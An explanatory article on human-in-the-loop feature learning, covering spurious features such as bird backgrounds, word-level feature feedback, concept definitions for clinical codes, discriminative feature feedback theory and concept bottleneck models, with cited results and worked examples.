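# Human-in-the-loop feature learning: how human feedback shapes what models represent

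## What does it mean to shape a model's features with human input?

Human-in-the-loop feature learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which people influence what a model encodes about its data, as well as the answers it gives. They do this by providing information that correct answers alone leave out. For example, a birdwatcher might label beak shapes in photographs already labeled by species, or a factory inspector might point out that a fault detector reacted to a shadow.

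The methods combine two older lines of work, feature learning and human-in-the-loop learning. Engineers once designed by hand the properties that a program would look for in its data. In feature learning, the training procedure finds these properties, or features, instead. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) stress in *Representation Learning* that how well the system works depends heavily on which features the procedure finds. Human-in-the-loop learning brings people back into the process as teachers of a system that finds most of its features by itself.

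### Representations, features and concepts

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of layers. A photograph enters as a grid of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The intermediate numbers that the network uses to produce its output are its *representation* of the photograph. A *feature* is a property of the input that the representation encodes, such as whether the scene contains water. Researchers often look for a feature with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the representation. A *concept* is a property that people recognise and can name, such as "has a hooked beak". A feature may match one concept, mix several or match nothing people can name. The raw variables given to the network, such as the words of a document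 or the diagnostic codes in a medical record, are called input features.

Training sets a network's weights. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the procedure in a form still recognisable today. The network produces outputs *y* for the training examples, and the error *E* = ½ Σ (*y* − *d*)² measures how far they are from the desired outputs *d*. Back-propagation works backwards from the output to find how *E* would change with each weight *w*. Gradient descent then changes every weight by Δ*w* = −ε ∂*E*/∂*w*, a small step in the direction that lowers the error, where ε sets the size of the step. The cycle then repeats. Because the error formula includes only the outputs, the "hidden" units between input and output take on whatever role helps to reduce the error.

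In one of the 1986 experiments, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to name the related person. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input didn't indicate nationality or age. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, one of the six hidden units for people separated the English from the Italians, another encoded the generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The network also got the four remaining facts right. These learned features matched concepts that a person would use, but the training procedure doesn't require that.

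### Why task labels leave the features open

Suppose someone trains a network on 100 photographs, 60 labelled "landbird" and 40 labelled "waterbird", with no other labels. Of the landbirds, 57 are on land, and of the waterbirds, 38 are on water. The network could learn a background feature and answer "waterbird" whenever there is water, which would get 95 photographs right. It could also learn a body-shape feature, which would get 96 right if reeds hid the bird in four photographs and the network misclassified those. Body shape fits the labels better by only one photograph, and more pictures from the same places would hardly widen the gap.

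If we paste every bird onto the opposite background, the shape rule still gets 96 right, but the background rule gets only 5, the birds that were out of place before. Background is a *spurious feature* here because it predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to it.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give an even simpler example. They trained a network to distinguish stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could classify these images by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Tests on images like the training images could not have shown which rule it used. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved.

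D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models with about the same error on held-out data from the training distribution. Which model it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, and models that differ only in their seed can behave very differently on new kinds of data. They distinguish this from cases where using a shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution. For example, surgeons' ink marks around a suspicious skin lesion reflect the doctor's own judgement, so the most accurate model on such images has to use them. Human input only has to pick among models when several fit equally well, but when a shortcut improves accuracy, it has to steer training away from a feature that helps predict the label, which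 may lower accuracy on ordinary test images.

Without human input, networks tend to favour features that are easy to learn. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks on objects whose colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. Colour was far easier to decode from the trained network than shape, and in a similar experiment shape was easier to decode than texture. The same ranking already held in networks with random, untrained weights. In another experiment, on strings of binary digits, networks favoured a simple feature that agreed with the label 80% of the time over a complicated one that agreed 90% of the time. A network could therefore favour water over body shape even if body shape predicted the label better by more than one photograph.

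The Waterbirds dataset is a well-known real counterpart to the bird example. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes, with 95% of each type on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Standard training reached 97.3% average test accuracy, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

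Newer models still have this problem. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports a retest in which models with standard training scored 74.9% on the worst combination, and 33.4% when the training set contained no mismatched birds. The paper also tested large pretrained models without further training. CLIP, which matches images with captions, scored 31.5%, and Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, scored 70.6% even when prompted to ignore the background. Some of those errors may come from which species the dataset counts as waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer then raised the 33.4% to about 92% with a small amount of human input. They trained a detector on labels marking bird and background patches in just 287 images, and used it to swap backgrounds throughout the training set.

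### Having a feature and using it

A network that classifies birds by their background may still represent the birds themselves. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested networks trained on Waterbirds on the same birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, and from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds. The networks had learned features of the birds' bodies, but the last layer gave the background too much weight. In Roder and Schweighofer's retest, retraining only that layer on a small set with balanced backgrounds brought worst-group accuracy to 90.7%.

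This may be a favourable case, because the networks had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the binary-digit experiment, Hermann and Lampinen could reliably recover the complicated feature only from networks that were using it. Shaping a model's features can therefore mean either adding a missing feature to the representation or changing how much the output relies on one already there.

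### The kinds of human input

People can do either job in several ways.

| Kind of input | What the person sees | What the person says or does | What it changes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature feedback | A class or an example, with its input features | "This word matters for this class; that one does not" | How much weight the model gives those input features |
| Concept labels | An example and a list of concepts | "Hooked beak: yes. Webbed feet: no" | Adds targets for chosen internal variables |
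| Concept interventions | The concept values that the model predicted | Supplies the right value | The value that feeds the final prediction; the weights change only if training makes use of the correction |
| Explanation corrections | An answer and the parts of the input behind it | "Right answer, but it relied on the water" | Adds a penalty for relying on that part, or new examples with that part altered |
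| Similarity judgements | Three items | Picks the odd one out | The distances between the items' representations |
| Feature demonstrations | A robot whose model lacks a property | Guides it from states where the property is strong to states where it is weak | Adds a feature to the robot's model of what the person wants |
| Choice of concepts in training data | The concepts that a dataset contains | "More birds on unusual backgrounds" | Which examples the model learns from |

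Concept labels are the most literal of these, especially in concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use them to predict the task label. Concept labels don't automatically solve the bird problem, because if they come from the same 100 photographs, water predicts "webbed feet" about as well as it predicts "waterbird".

Changing the training examples can weaken the correlation itself. *Mind the Tail* (2026) tests a method that selects Waterbirds training images to cover a broad range of concepts. Birds on mismatched backgrounds made up 18.8% of its selection, against less than 10% for the other methods. Random selection gave 52.3% worst-group accuracy. Random selection with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the concept-based selection gave 63.7%, still below the concept-based method. The mix therefore explains part of the gain, and the variety of images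 within each group seems to explain the rest.

### How the exchange runs

Two projects can collect the same kind of human input through quite different interaction protocols. A protocol specifies who starts the exchange, what the question is, when the model updates, and how widely each answer applies.

*Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira et al., 2023) sorts the field by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system picks examples from an unlabelled pool, often the ones it is least certain about, and asks a person to label them. In machine teaching, the human expert decides what the model should learn next. Interactive machine learning lies between the two. The difference matters for spurious features because a network that relies on background may classify a duck on grass as a landbird with high confidence, and so never select that image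 for labelling, while a person browsing its mistakes would notice the problem.

The question put to a person is often just a request for another task label, which does not narrow the choice of feature. It can also be about a concept, a region of the image or the model's explanation. Much of the theory treats the person as an oracle who always answers correctly, while working systems have to allow for human error, as *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) points out.

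Updates can come after every answer, after a batch or at the end. Most systems retrain the model or re-optimise some part of it. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes an exception for industrial inspection, in which quality engineers review the errors and directly correct the system's stored representation of normal items, without retraining.

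Human feedback can apply to one example or to many. "This beak is hooked" applies to one photograph, while "the background never matters" applies to all of them. A general answer saves a lot of work, but if it is wrong, the error affects every photograph.

A project can also gather all its annotations once, before training, so that the annotation cost is known in advance. The 287 labelled bird images were gathered this way, and any later model can reuse them. In a repeated loop, the model's current state determines the next question or correction, so the answers address that model's weaknesses and may suit another model less well. Many experiments use a simulated user, a program that answers from stored annotations. This tests the updating procedure but reveals little about how people would respond.

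### Ratings of whole outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots, is the best-known use of human feedback in current AI. A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*, such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for changing its original behaviour too much.

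This changes the chatbot's representation too, but the person doesn't say how it should change. If answer A is both more accurate and longer than answer B, a preference for A is equally consistent with rewarding accuracy and rewarding length. This is the same problem as in the bird example, except that the person gives a comparison instead of a label. More comparisons can separate the two explanations if some of them are between a short, accurate answer and a long, wrong one.

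In robotics, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that resolving such ambiguity takes more data than non-expert users can practically supply. If the robot's feature set leaves out what the user cares about, the robot fails at the task the user wanted, so some recent systems let users edit the feature set. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers corrections, instructions and preferences about particular objects as well as ratings.

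### Measuring success

Researchers judge these methods by four main measures. Concept accuracy is how often the model's value for a concept matches the human definition or annotation. Agreement with human similarity judgements can be measured, for example, as the share of triples in which the odd one out according to the model's representation is the one people pick; guessing would give one third. Task accuracy is the score on new examples like the training data, which is about 95% for the background rule. Accuracy after a data shift is the score once the spurious connection no longer holds, which is 5% for the same rule.

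D'Amour and colleagues describe several ways to run the shifted test. Researchers can score the model on each combination of bird and background separately, score it on a whole test set with a different mix of combinations, or show it the same bird on two backgrounds and see whether its answer changes.

Models whose explanations highlight the right object are not always more accurate when the background changes. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) compares how closely models' explanations highlighted the bird in an image with how accurate the models were on images with swapped backgrounds. Across all the models trained, the match between explanation and bird accounted for only about 8% of the variation in accuracy on those images. One of the models whose explanations fitted the bird best had the worst accuracy after the swap.

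## Can people mark relevant input features instead of labelling more examples?

People can mark relevant features in text and in tables of codes, and researchers were trying this well before deep learning. Someone who sorts messages into baseball and hockey already knows that "puck" suggests hockey. A classifier has to learn this from labelled messages, along with the relevance of thousands of other words. Feature feedback lets the person tell the classifier directly.

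### Asking about words as well as documents

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, added questions about words to active learning. Their program trains a support vector machine, a classifier that multiplies each word count in a document by a learned weight, adds up the results and picks the class according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. Each round has four steps:

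1. The program picks the document it is least certain about from a random pool of 500, and the user labels it.
2. The program retrains the classifier and shows the user ten words or short phrases that seem to separate the classes best so far.
3. The user ticks the ones that help to tell the classes apart, without saying which class each one favours.
4. The program multiplies the counts of the ticked words by 10 in every document.

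The multiplication works because the training procedure penalizes large weights. A word with counts ten times larger can shift the total just as far with a tenth of the weight, so the classifier relies on it more. In the paper's two-word example, the classifier at first gives both words weights of equal size. After the scaling, the ticked word gets ten times the weight of the other, and its counts are also ten times larger. Unticked words keep their original counts, so the classifier can still use words the user overlooked.

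Raghavan and colleagues tested whether people can tell which words are useful for classification. Eight volunteers judged words one at a time, covering five topics between them. The researchers compared their choices with the 20 most informative words for each topic, calculated from the full set of labels. The volunteers found 65% of these words on average, while a classifier that had seen 50 labelled documents found 38%. Judging a word also took about a fifth as long as judging a document.

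The researchers then replayed the volunteers' answers in simulated training runs. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier finds most of the relevant documents and wrongly flags few others. After seven labelled documents, word feedback raised F1 from 0.35 to 0.60 for telling cars from motorcycles, from 0.61 to 0.73 for spotting news about company earnings, and from 0.04 to 0.60 for spotting news about Hurricane Mitch. Reports on Hurricane George also use words such as "storm" and "damage", but none of them contain "Mitch". A person can easily pick out the name, but seven documents give the classifier little evidence that it is more useful than the other words.

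The benefit can fade quickly as labels accumulate. With 22 labelled documents, the scores for cars and motorcycles were 0.71 without word feedback and 0.73 with it. With 1,000, the classifier did best when it used the entire vocabulary. Word feedback therefore mainly replaces the first few dozen labels. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) later introduced DUALIST, which learns from labels on both words and documents and updates fast enough for live use.

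### Turning a marked word into a training constraint

A tick marks a word as relevant but doesn't show which class the word favours, so the classifier has to learn that from labelled documents. In *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (2008), Druck, Mann and McCallum used statements that name the class, such as "'puck' suggests hockey", and needed no labelled documents.

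The researchers turned each statement into a target for the model's behaviour on unlabelled documents. For example, across messages that contain "puck", the model should give hockey an average probability of 90%. A term in the training objective, called a generalized expectation criterion, scores this average. The researchers used 90% as a fixed rule of thumb because they doubted that users could estimate such figures accurately.

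The model gives a document **x** the label *y* with probability

*p*(*y* | **x**) = exp(Σᵢ θ*ᵧᵢ* *xᵢ*) / *Z*(**x**),

where *xᵢ* is the count of word *i*, θ*ᵧᵢ* is the weight linking that word to label *y*, and *Z*(**x**) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For each marked word *k*, let *q*(*y* | *k*) be the average of *p*(*y* | **x**) over the unlabelled documents that contain *k*, and let *t*(*y* | *k*) be the target. Training then maximises

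*O* = − Σₖ Σᵧ *t*(*y* | *k*) log [ *t*(*y* | *k*) / *q*(*y* | *k*) ] − Σⱼ θ*ⱼ*² / 2σ²,

where *j* runs over all the weights and σ sets how strongly training holds them down.

The first part is a penalty for each marked word, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's average matches the target. If the model gives hockey an average probability of 50% across messages containing "puck", the penalty is 0.37. It falls to 0.04 at 80% and to zero at the 90% target, then rises to 0.14 at 99%, because exceeding the target is also penalized. Since the constraint applies only to the average, the model can still classify an individual message that mentions a puck as baseball.

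The second part of the objective penalises large weights, which spreads the effect of a mark to other words. Suppose someone marks "puck", and "goal" often appears alongside it. Putting a weight of 2 on "puck" alone adds 4 to the sum of squared weights, while a weight of 1 on each word adds only 2 and has the same effect on a message that contains each word once. Training therefore links the unmarked word "goal" to hockey, and the model can recognise hockey messages that contain no marked words.

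Druck and colleagues tested how much this spreading matters. On the baseball and hockey messages, a simulated annotator accepted about 11 of 50 suggested words, and the model reached an F1 of 0.915. When the model could use only the marked words, its F1 fell to 0.853. A comparison method that learned from labelled messages needed about 40 labelled messages to match the full model. The method did less well at separating positive film reviews from negative ones. The simulated annotator accepted fewer than five of the 50 suggested words, and F1 was 0.623. Choosing the 50 words using the true labels raised F1 to 0.797, so the method's performance depends heavily on which words the program suggests.

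### Building a concept from input features

In both of these systems, the marks connect words directly to the task label. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) adds named concepts between the input features and the label, motivated mainly by hospital records. These records list diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures as very specific codes, while clinicians think in terms of conditions such as anxiety. Labelling patients for anxiety would mean reading their charts, so people instead tell the program which codes belong to the concept.

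The concept definitions form a binary matrix *A* with a row for each input feature and a column for each concept. If *Aᵢⱼ* = 1, feature *i* belongs to concept *j*. The concept is present if the record contains at least one of its features:

*cⱼ* = 1 if Σᵢ *Aᵢⱼ xᵢ* ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise,

where *xᵢ* is the number of times code *i* appears. The model then predicts the task label from the concepts alone, as *ŷ* = σ(Σⱼ *Wⱼ cⱼ* + *b*), where σ is the same 0-to-1 function as in the reward model's formula. A clinician can read the list of codes under "anxiety" and see exactly what the model means by the word.

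To learn the matrix, the program works through one concept at a time:

1. **Seed.** The user names one feature for each concept before the questions begin.
2. **Score for predictiveness.** The program temporarily adds each untried feature to the concept and measures the model's accuracy, leaving *W* and *b* as they are.
3. **Score for likely acceptance.** The program estimates how likely the user is to accept each feature, based on earlier answers about similar ones. It treats two codes as similar if they tend to appear in the same patients' records.
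4. **Question.** From the most predictive features (the top 5% in the main experiments), the program proposes the one that the user is most likely to accept.
5. **Update.** If the user accepts, the program sets *Aᵢⱼ* to 1 and refits *W* and *b*. If the user rejects the feature, the definition stays the same. Either answer feeds into later acceptance scores.

Suppose a clinician has seeded "anxiety" with the diagnosis "generalized anxiety", and the model's accuracy is 60.0%. Four of the untried codes might score as follows (the numbers are invented):

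| Code | Accuracy if added | Estimated chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Other insomnia | 61.4% | 0.3 |
| Lorazepam | 61.0% | 0.7 |
| Unspecified anxiety | 60.7% | 0.6 |
| Panic disorder | 60.1% | 0.8 |

If the program keeps the three most predictive codes, panic disorder drops out, since adding it would hardly improve the model. Of the remaining three, lorazepam, a sedative prescribed for anxiety, is the most likely to be accepted, so the program proposes it and the clinician accepts. A patient with two lorazepam prescriptions and no anxiety diagnosis now counts as having anxiety, and the program refits the weights. In the next round, the related drug clonazepam gets a higher acceptance score because many of the same patients take it. If insomnia comes up, the clinician should reject it because it is a different condition from anxiety, even though it would have raised accuracy the most.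 The task labels can't reveal this difference, since insomnia may predict the same outcomes as anxiety.

Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on two tasks. The first was to use the words in a restaurant's Yelp reviews to predict whether its rating was high or low, with service, pleasant ambiance and good food texture as concepts. The second was to use the records of 9,802 patients with depression to predict who would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. Its concepts were anxiety, addiction, hospital visits and female gender. The researchers had removed the recorded gender, so the model had to infer it from other codes. Each concept got 10 proposals, and the researchers repeated the runs with 25 sets of seeds. The first author listed the correct features for each concept, with advice from a psychiatrist for the clinical ones, and a simulated user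 accepted whatever was on the list.

| Method | Concept accuracy, Yelp | Task accuracy, Yelp | Concept accuracy, clinical | Task accuracy, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and Doshi-Velez's method | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.606 |
| Active learning from concept labels | 0.612 | 0.753 | 0.598 | 0.581 |
| Topic model with word feedback | 0.596 | 0.811 | 0.648 | 0.611 |
| Neural network without concepts | – | 0.909 | – | 0.635 |

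Asking about features gave much more accurate concepts than asking the same number of questions about whole restaurants or patients. The active-learning version of the food texture concept gave high weight to "creamy", but also to "macdonalds", "addition" and "perhaps". The feature-based version contained only "juicy", "moist" and "creamy". The test suits the feature-based method because the correct concepts were themselves lists of features, the form this method can learn.

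The plain neural network predicted restaurant ratings far better, although it had only three hidden units, the same number as the other model had concepts. Three numbers are therefore enough to predict the ratings well. The other model did worse because each of its concepts had to be a yes-or-no answer based on a list of words that a person accepts. No method did well on the clinical task. The best one tested, a random forest, scored 0.670, where guessing would give 0.5.

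The program's choice of questions also helped. To simulate a person writing definitions by hand, the researchers added features drawn at random from the correct lists. The clinical model needed about 50 of these per concept to match the method's results with 10 proposals. The Yelp model never matched them, apparently because some words that belong to a concept make the predictions worse.

A practising psychiatrist tried an earlier version of the tool, described in *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, and found most decisions "almost instantaneous". Unlike a simulated user, the psychiatrist hesitated over features that clearly went along with a concept but might not be close enough to count, such as group psychotherapy for anxiety and type II diabetes for overweight. The psychiatrist's final definition of anxiety consisted of two diagnoses and three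 sedatives, including lorazepam and clonazepam.

### Naming the feature that separates two examples

It can be hard to name a feature that identifies a whole class. Other animals besides zebras have stripes, so stripes don't identify a zebra, but they do distinguish it from a horse. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) builds a learning protocol on comparisons like this. For each new example, the learner predicts a label and justifies it with an earlier example. If the label is wrong, the teacher corrects it and names a feature that separates the two examples. In the paper's illustration, the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher corrects the label to fish and gives "lives in water" as the distinguishing feature.

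Some mammals live in water too, so the feature doesn't separate all fish from all mammals. It only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. The theory assumes that:

- the examples fall into *m* groups, unknown to the learner, and everything within a group has the same label
- for any two groups with different labels, there is a single feature that is true of every member of one and false of every member of the other
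- the teacher always names such a feature.

The learner keeps a list of rules, each tied to an earlier example and applied only when all its conditions hold. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the learner adds the opposite of the teacher's feature to that rule as a new condition. The horse's rule, for instance, gains "does not live in water". If no rule fits, the learner predicts the label of the first example it received. If that is wrong, it starts a new rule with the feature that the teacher names.

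With *m* groups, this learner makes at most *m*² mistakes. Every condition it adds to a rule is true of the whole group that the rule's example came from. Later members of that group therefore fit the rule, and the learner never starts a second rule for the group, so there are at most *m* rules. Each rule starts with one condition, and each further condition permanently excludes at least one other group, so a rule has at most *m* conditions. Each mistake adds exactly one condition, so there can be at most *m* × *m* mistakes. With ten groups, the limit is 100 mistakes, whether there are 20 possible features or 20 million.

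Dasgupta and colleagues ran the algorithm on a dataset of 101 animals with 21 yes-or-no features. It made 14 mistakes before it classified them all correctly, and ended up with separate rules for land reptiles and aquatic reptiles, although the labels didn't distinguish them. A program took the place of the human teacher and picked a separating feature at random after each mistake. A person might have chosen better features.

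A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that the protocol seems to shift the whole effort of building the classifier to the user. The animal experiment partly supports this objection, since the teacher supplied all 14 conditions in the final rules. The learner found the cases where a condition was missing and decided which rule to add it to.

### When the teacher makes mistakes

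The limit of *m*² assumes a perfect teacher. In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) proved that no algorithm can improve on the order of *m*² even with such a teacher, then allowed up to *k* exceptions. An exception can be a teacher's error or an animal, such as the platypus, that does not fit simple rules. Giving each exception its own group may force other groups to split, because a single feature must still separate every pair of groups. In the worst case, one exception turns a single group into more groups than there are features.

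Their algorithm avoids this by waiting for several examples to support a condition before adding it. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives a simpler remedy. In this version, a sound rule never needs more than *m* − 1 conditions, so the learner deletes any rule that reaches *m*. The learner then makes at most *m*(*m* − 1) + *mk* mistakes. For ten groups and five exceptions, the limit is 140. The earlier algorithm's limit is 915 if all the exceptions could point to the same wrong feature.

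In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) drop the assumption about groups. They allow any set of possible teachers, where each teacher has a rule for labelling examples and a rule for choosing which feature to name. They define a dimension *d* for each set, based on how long a sequence of examples and answers can keep forcing the learner into errors. They prove that *d* equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case.

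One of their examples shows how much naming a feature can help. Each input is an endless string of zeros and ones, and the label is the digit at one fixed position, which the learner doesn't know. With labels alone, an adversary can choose strings that make the learner wrong every time, forever. With feature feedback, the learner can answer 0 and cite the all-zero string until it makes its first mistake. The teacher then has to name the position that makes the two strings' labels differ, which reveals the whole rule, so the learner makes only one mistake. Real teachers rarely know a rule this precisely, and the example relies on a feature that is identical to the label.

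Teacher errors can do more damage here than in ordinary learning from labels. Bar Oz and colleagues give a general method that makes at most (*k* + 1)*d* + *k* mistakes when the teacher errs in *k* rounds, and show that for some sets of teachers no method can do much better. Each error can cause about *d* further mistakes, whereas with labels alone each additional error eventually adds only about one. In the worst cases, the learner needs *d* answers about the same earlier example to work out the rule, and fewer answers reveal nothing about it. If the teacher mislabelled that example, the learner can make *d* mistakes before finding out that the answers were useless. Sabato's limit shows that the damage is smaller when the examples fall into groups. It is still unknown which properties of a problem determine how well it tolerates errors.

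### Inputs that people can't judge one at a time

All of these methods require a person to know what an input feature means without seeing the rest of the example. This can be hard even when the feature is a word. "Ct" is a strong sign that a news story is about company earnings, but one of Raghavan and colleagues' volunteers marked it as irrelevant, and realised that it stood for "cents" only when she read the documents.

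Marking pixel positions as relevant doesn't work for photographs. The pixel in row 80, column 120 may show a beak in one picture and reeds in the next, so nobody can mark it as relevant or irrelevant to "hooked beak" across all pictures. For the same reason, a birdwatcher can't make a classifier ignore water by marking pixel positions. Lage and Doshi-Velez's matrix couldn't define a beak either, because there is no list of pixels where a bright spot at any one of them means a beak is present.

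Discriminative feature feedback has the same difficulty with photographs. A teacher can easily say "lives in water", but the learner must be able to check whether the next animal does. The animal dataset already listed which animals had each feature. Dasgupta and colleagues suggested that neural networks could supply named features for other kinds of data, but a network has to learn what each name refers to before anyone can use that feature in a rule.

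## How are human concept labels built into a neural network?

People can label concepts in a photograph, such as whether a bird has a hooked beak, even though they can't usefully mark its pixels. Training can use these labels as extra targets for the network to predict. A concept bottleneck model goes further and bases its answer only on its concept predictions.

### The concept bottleneck

Researchers tried this idea on faces and animals in 2009, but networks trained to predict answers directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple method for converting almost any modern network to use it.

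A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept predictor *g* turns the input *x* into *k* numbers, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), one for each concept. The task predictor *f* turns those numbers into the answer, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*), and has no other access to the input. To build one, Koh and colleagues resize a layer of an existing network to *k* units and train each unit to match one concept label. The training examples need both concept labels and task labels, but the finished model takes only the input.

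Suppose a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds using three concepts, and its final layer is linear. It gets a photograph of a cormorant, a waterbird with webbed feet and a hooked beak (the numbers are invented):

| Concept | Predicted probability | Weight for "waterbird" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | 0.9 | +4 | +3.6 |
| Flat bill | 0.2 | +2 | +0.4 |
| Hooked beak | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
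| Constant | | | −2.0 |

The contributions add up to 1.2, and σ(1.2) = 0.77, so the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 77%. The table is a complete account of how the concepts led to the answer. If the model had given webbed feet a probability of only 0.1, the total would have been −2.0 and the probability of "waterbird" 12%. A person who spots such a mistake can correct it with a concept intervention. With 200 species instead of two classes, the final layer has a separate set of weights for each species, and the model picks the species with the highest total.

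### Three ways to train it

Training involves two losses. With ℓ as the penalty for a single wrong prediction, they are

concept loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(*gⱼ*(*xᵢ*), *cᵢⱼ*)

task loss = Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*g*(*xᵢ*)), *yᵢ*)

where *i* runs over the examples, *j* runs over the concepts, *cᵢⱼ* is a concept label and *yᵢ* is a task label. For yes-or-no concepts, ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes:

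- **Independent training** fits *g* to the concept labels and, separately, fits *f* to predict the task label from the true concept labels, by minimising Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*cᵢ*), *yᵢ*). In use, *f* receives predicted concepts, which contain errors that it never met in training.
- **Sequential training** fits *g* first and then fits *f* to the predictions of *g*. This lets *f* put less weight on concepts that *g* predicts badly.
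- **Joint training** fits both at once by minimising task loss + λ × concept loss. The task labels can then change what the concept units encode.

The weight λ on the concept loss determines how far training can reduce concept accuracy to improve the final answer. In the cormorant example, a hooked beak counts against "waterbird", so lowering the predicted probability of a hooked beak from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the probability of "waterbird" to 82%. This change reduces the task loss by 0.06 but increases the concept loss by 0.47. With λ = 1, the total loss rises, so training keeps the hooked-beak probability high. With λ = 0.01, the total loss falls, and the unit named "hooked beak" starts to detect hooked beaks less accurately. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose units have concept names but aren't trained to match them, while a very large λ makes joint training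 approach sequential training.

### The original experiments

Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays and bird photographs. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who had or were at risk of knee osteoarthritis, and covered 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients. The X-ray task was to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a standard measure of the disease's severity. The concepts were signs that radiologists use to decide the grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Two radiologists assessed the grade and the joint space, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements. A single radiologist assessed the other signs.

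The radiologists had assessed most of the signs only in patients who had osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some point, so the researchers entered zero for everyone else. That made the two lowest grades nearly impossible to tell apart by these signs, so the researchers merged them, leaving a scale from 0 to 3. They also dropped eight of the 18 signs because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images. Keeping such rare signs had made the predicted grades less accurate.

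The bird photographs came from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which has 11,788 images of 200 species. For each image, one crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds had marked 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The answers were noisy, since one person might call a belly red and another might call it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were marked as having black wings, they gave every crow photograph that label. They kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote.

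The table gives the errors on test images. For the X-rays, these are root-mean-square errors, which measure the typical size of an error. The grades run from 0 to 3, and the concepts are measured in standard deviations.

| Model | Species error, CUB | Concept error, CUB | Grade error, OAI | Concept error, OAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
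| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not worsen performance, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard network. On the birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the other two models' error rates were about 6.5 points higher than the standard network's. The researchers chose λ = 1 for the X-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds to get the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high.

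The standard network had no concept units, so Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to read the concepts from its activations. The probes did clearly worse than the bottleneck units. On the bird data, error rates understate the difference because most attributes are absent from most species, so a model can get a low error rate by usually predicting that an attribute is absent. On F1, which such predictions don't inflate, the bottleneck model scored 0.92 and the probe 0.77. Concept labels had therefore changed what the representation encoded, or at least how easily a linear probe could read it.

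The researchers also ran a harder version of the background test from the Waterbirds dataset. They gave each of the 200 species its own type of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 62.7% of the test images wrong, and the joint bottleneck model still got 48.2% wrong. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds in training, and the background predicts the concept less well than it predicts the species. With only two classes and two backgrounds, concept labels would do much less to keep a model from relying on the background.

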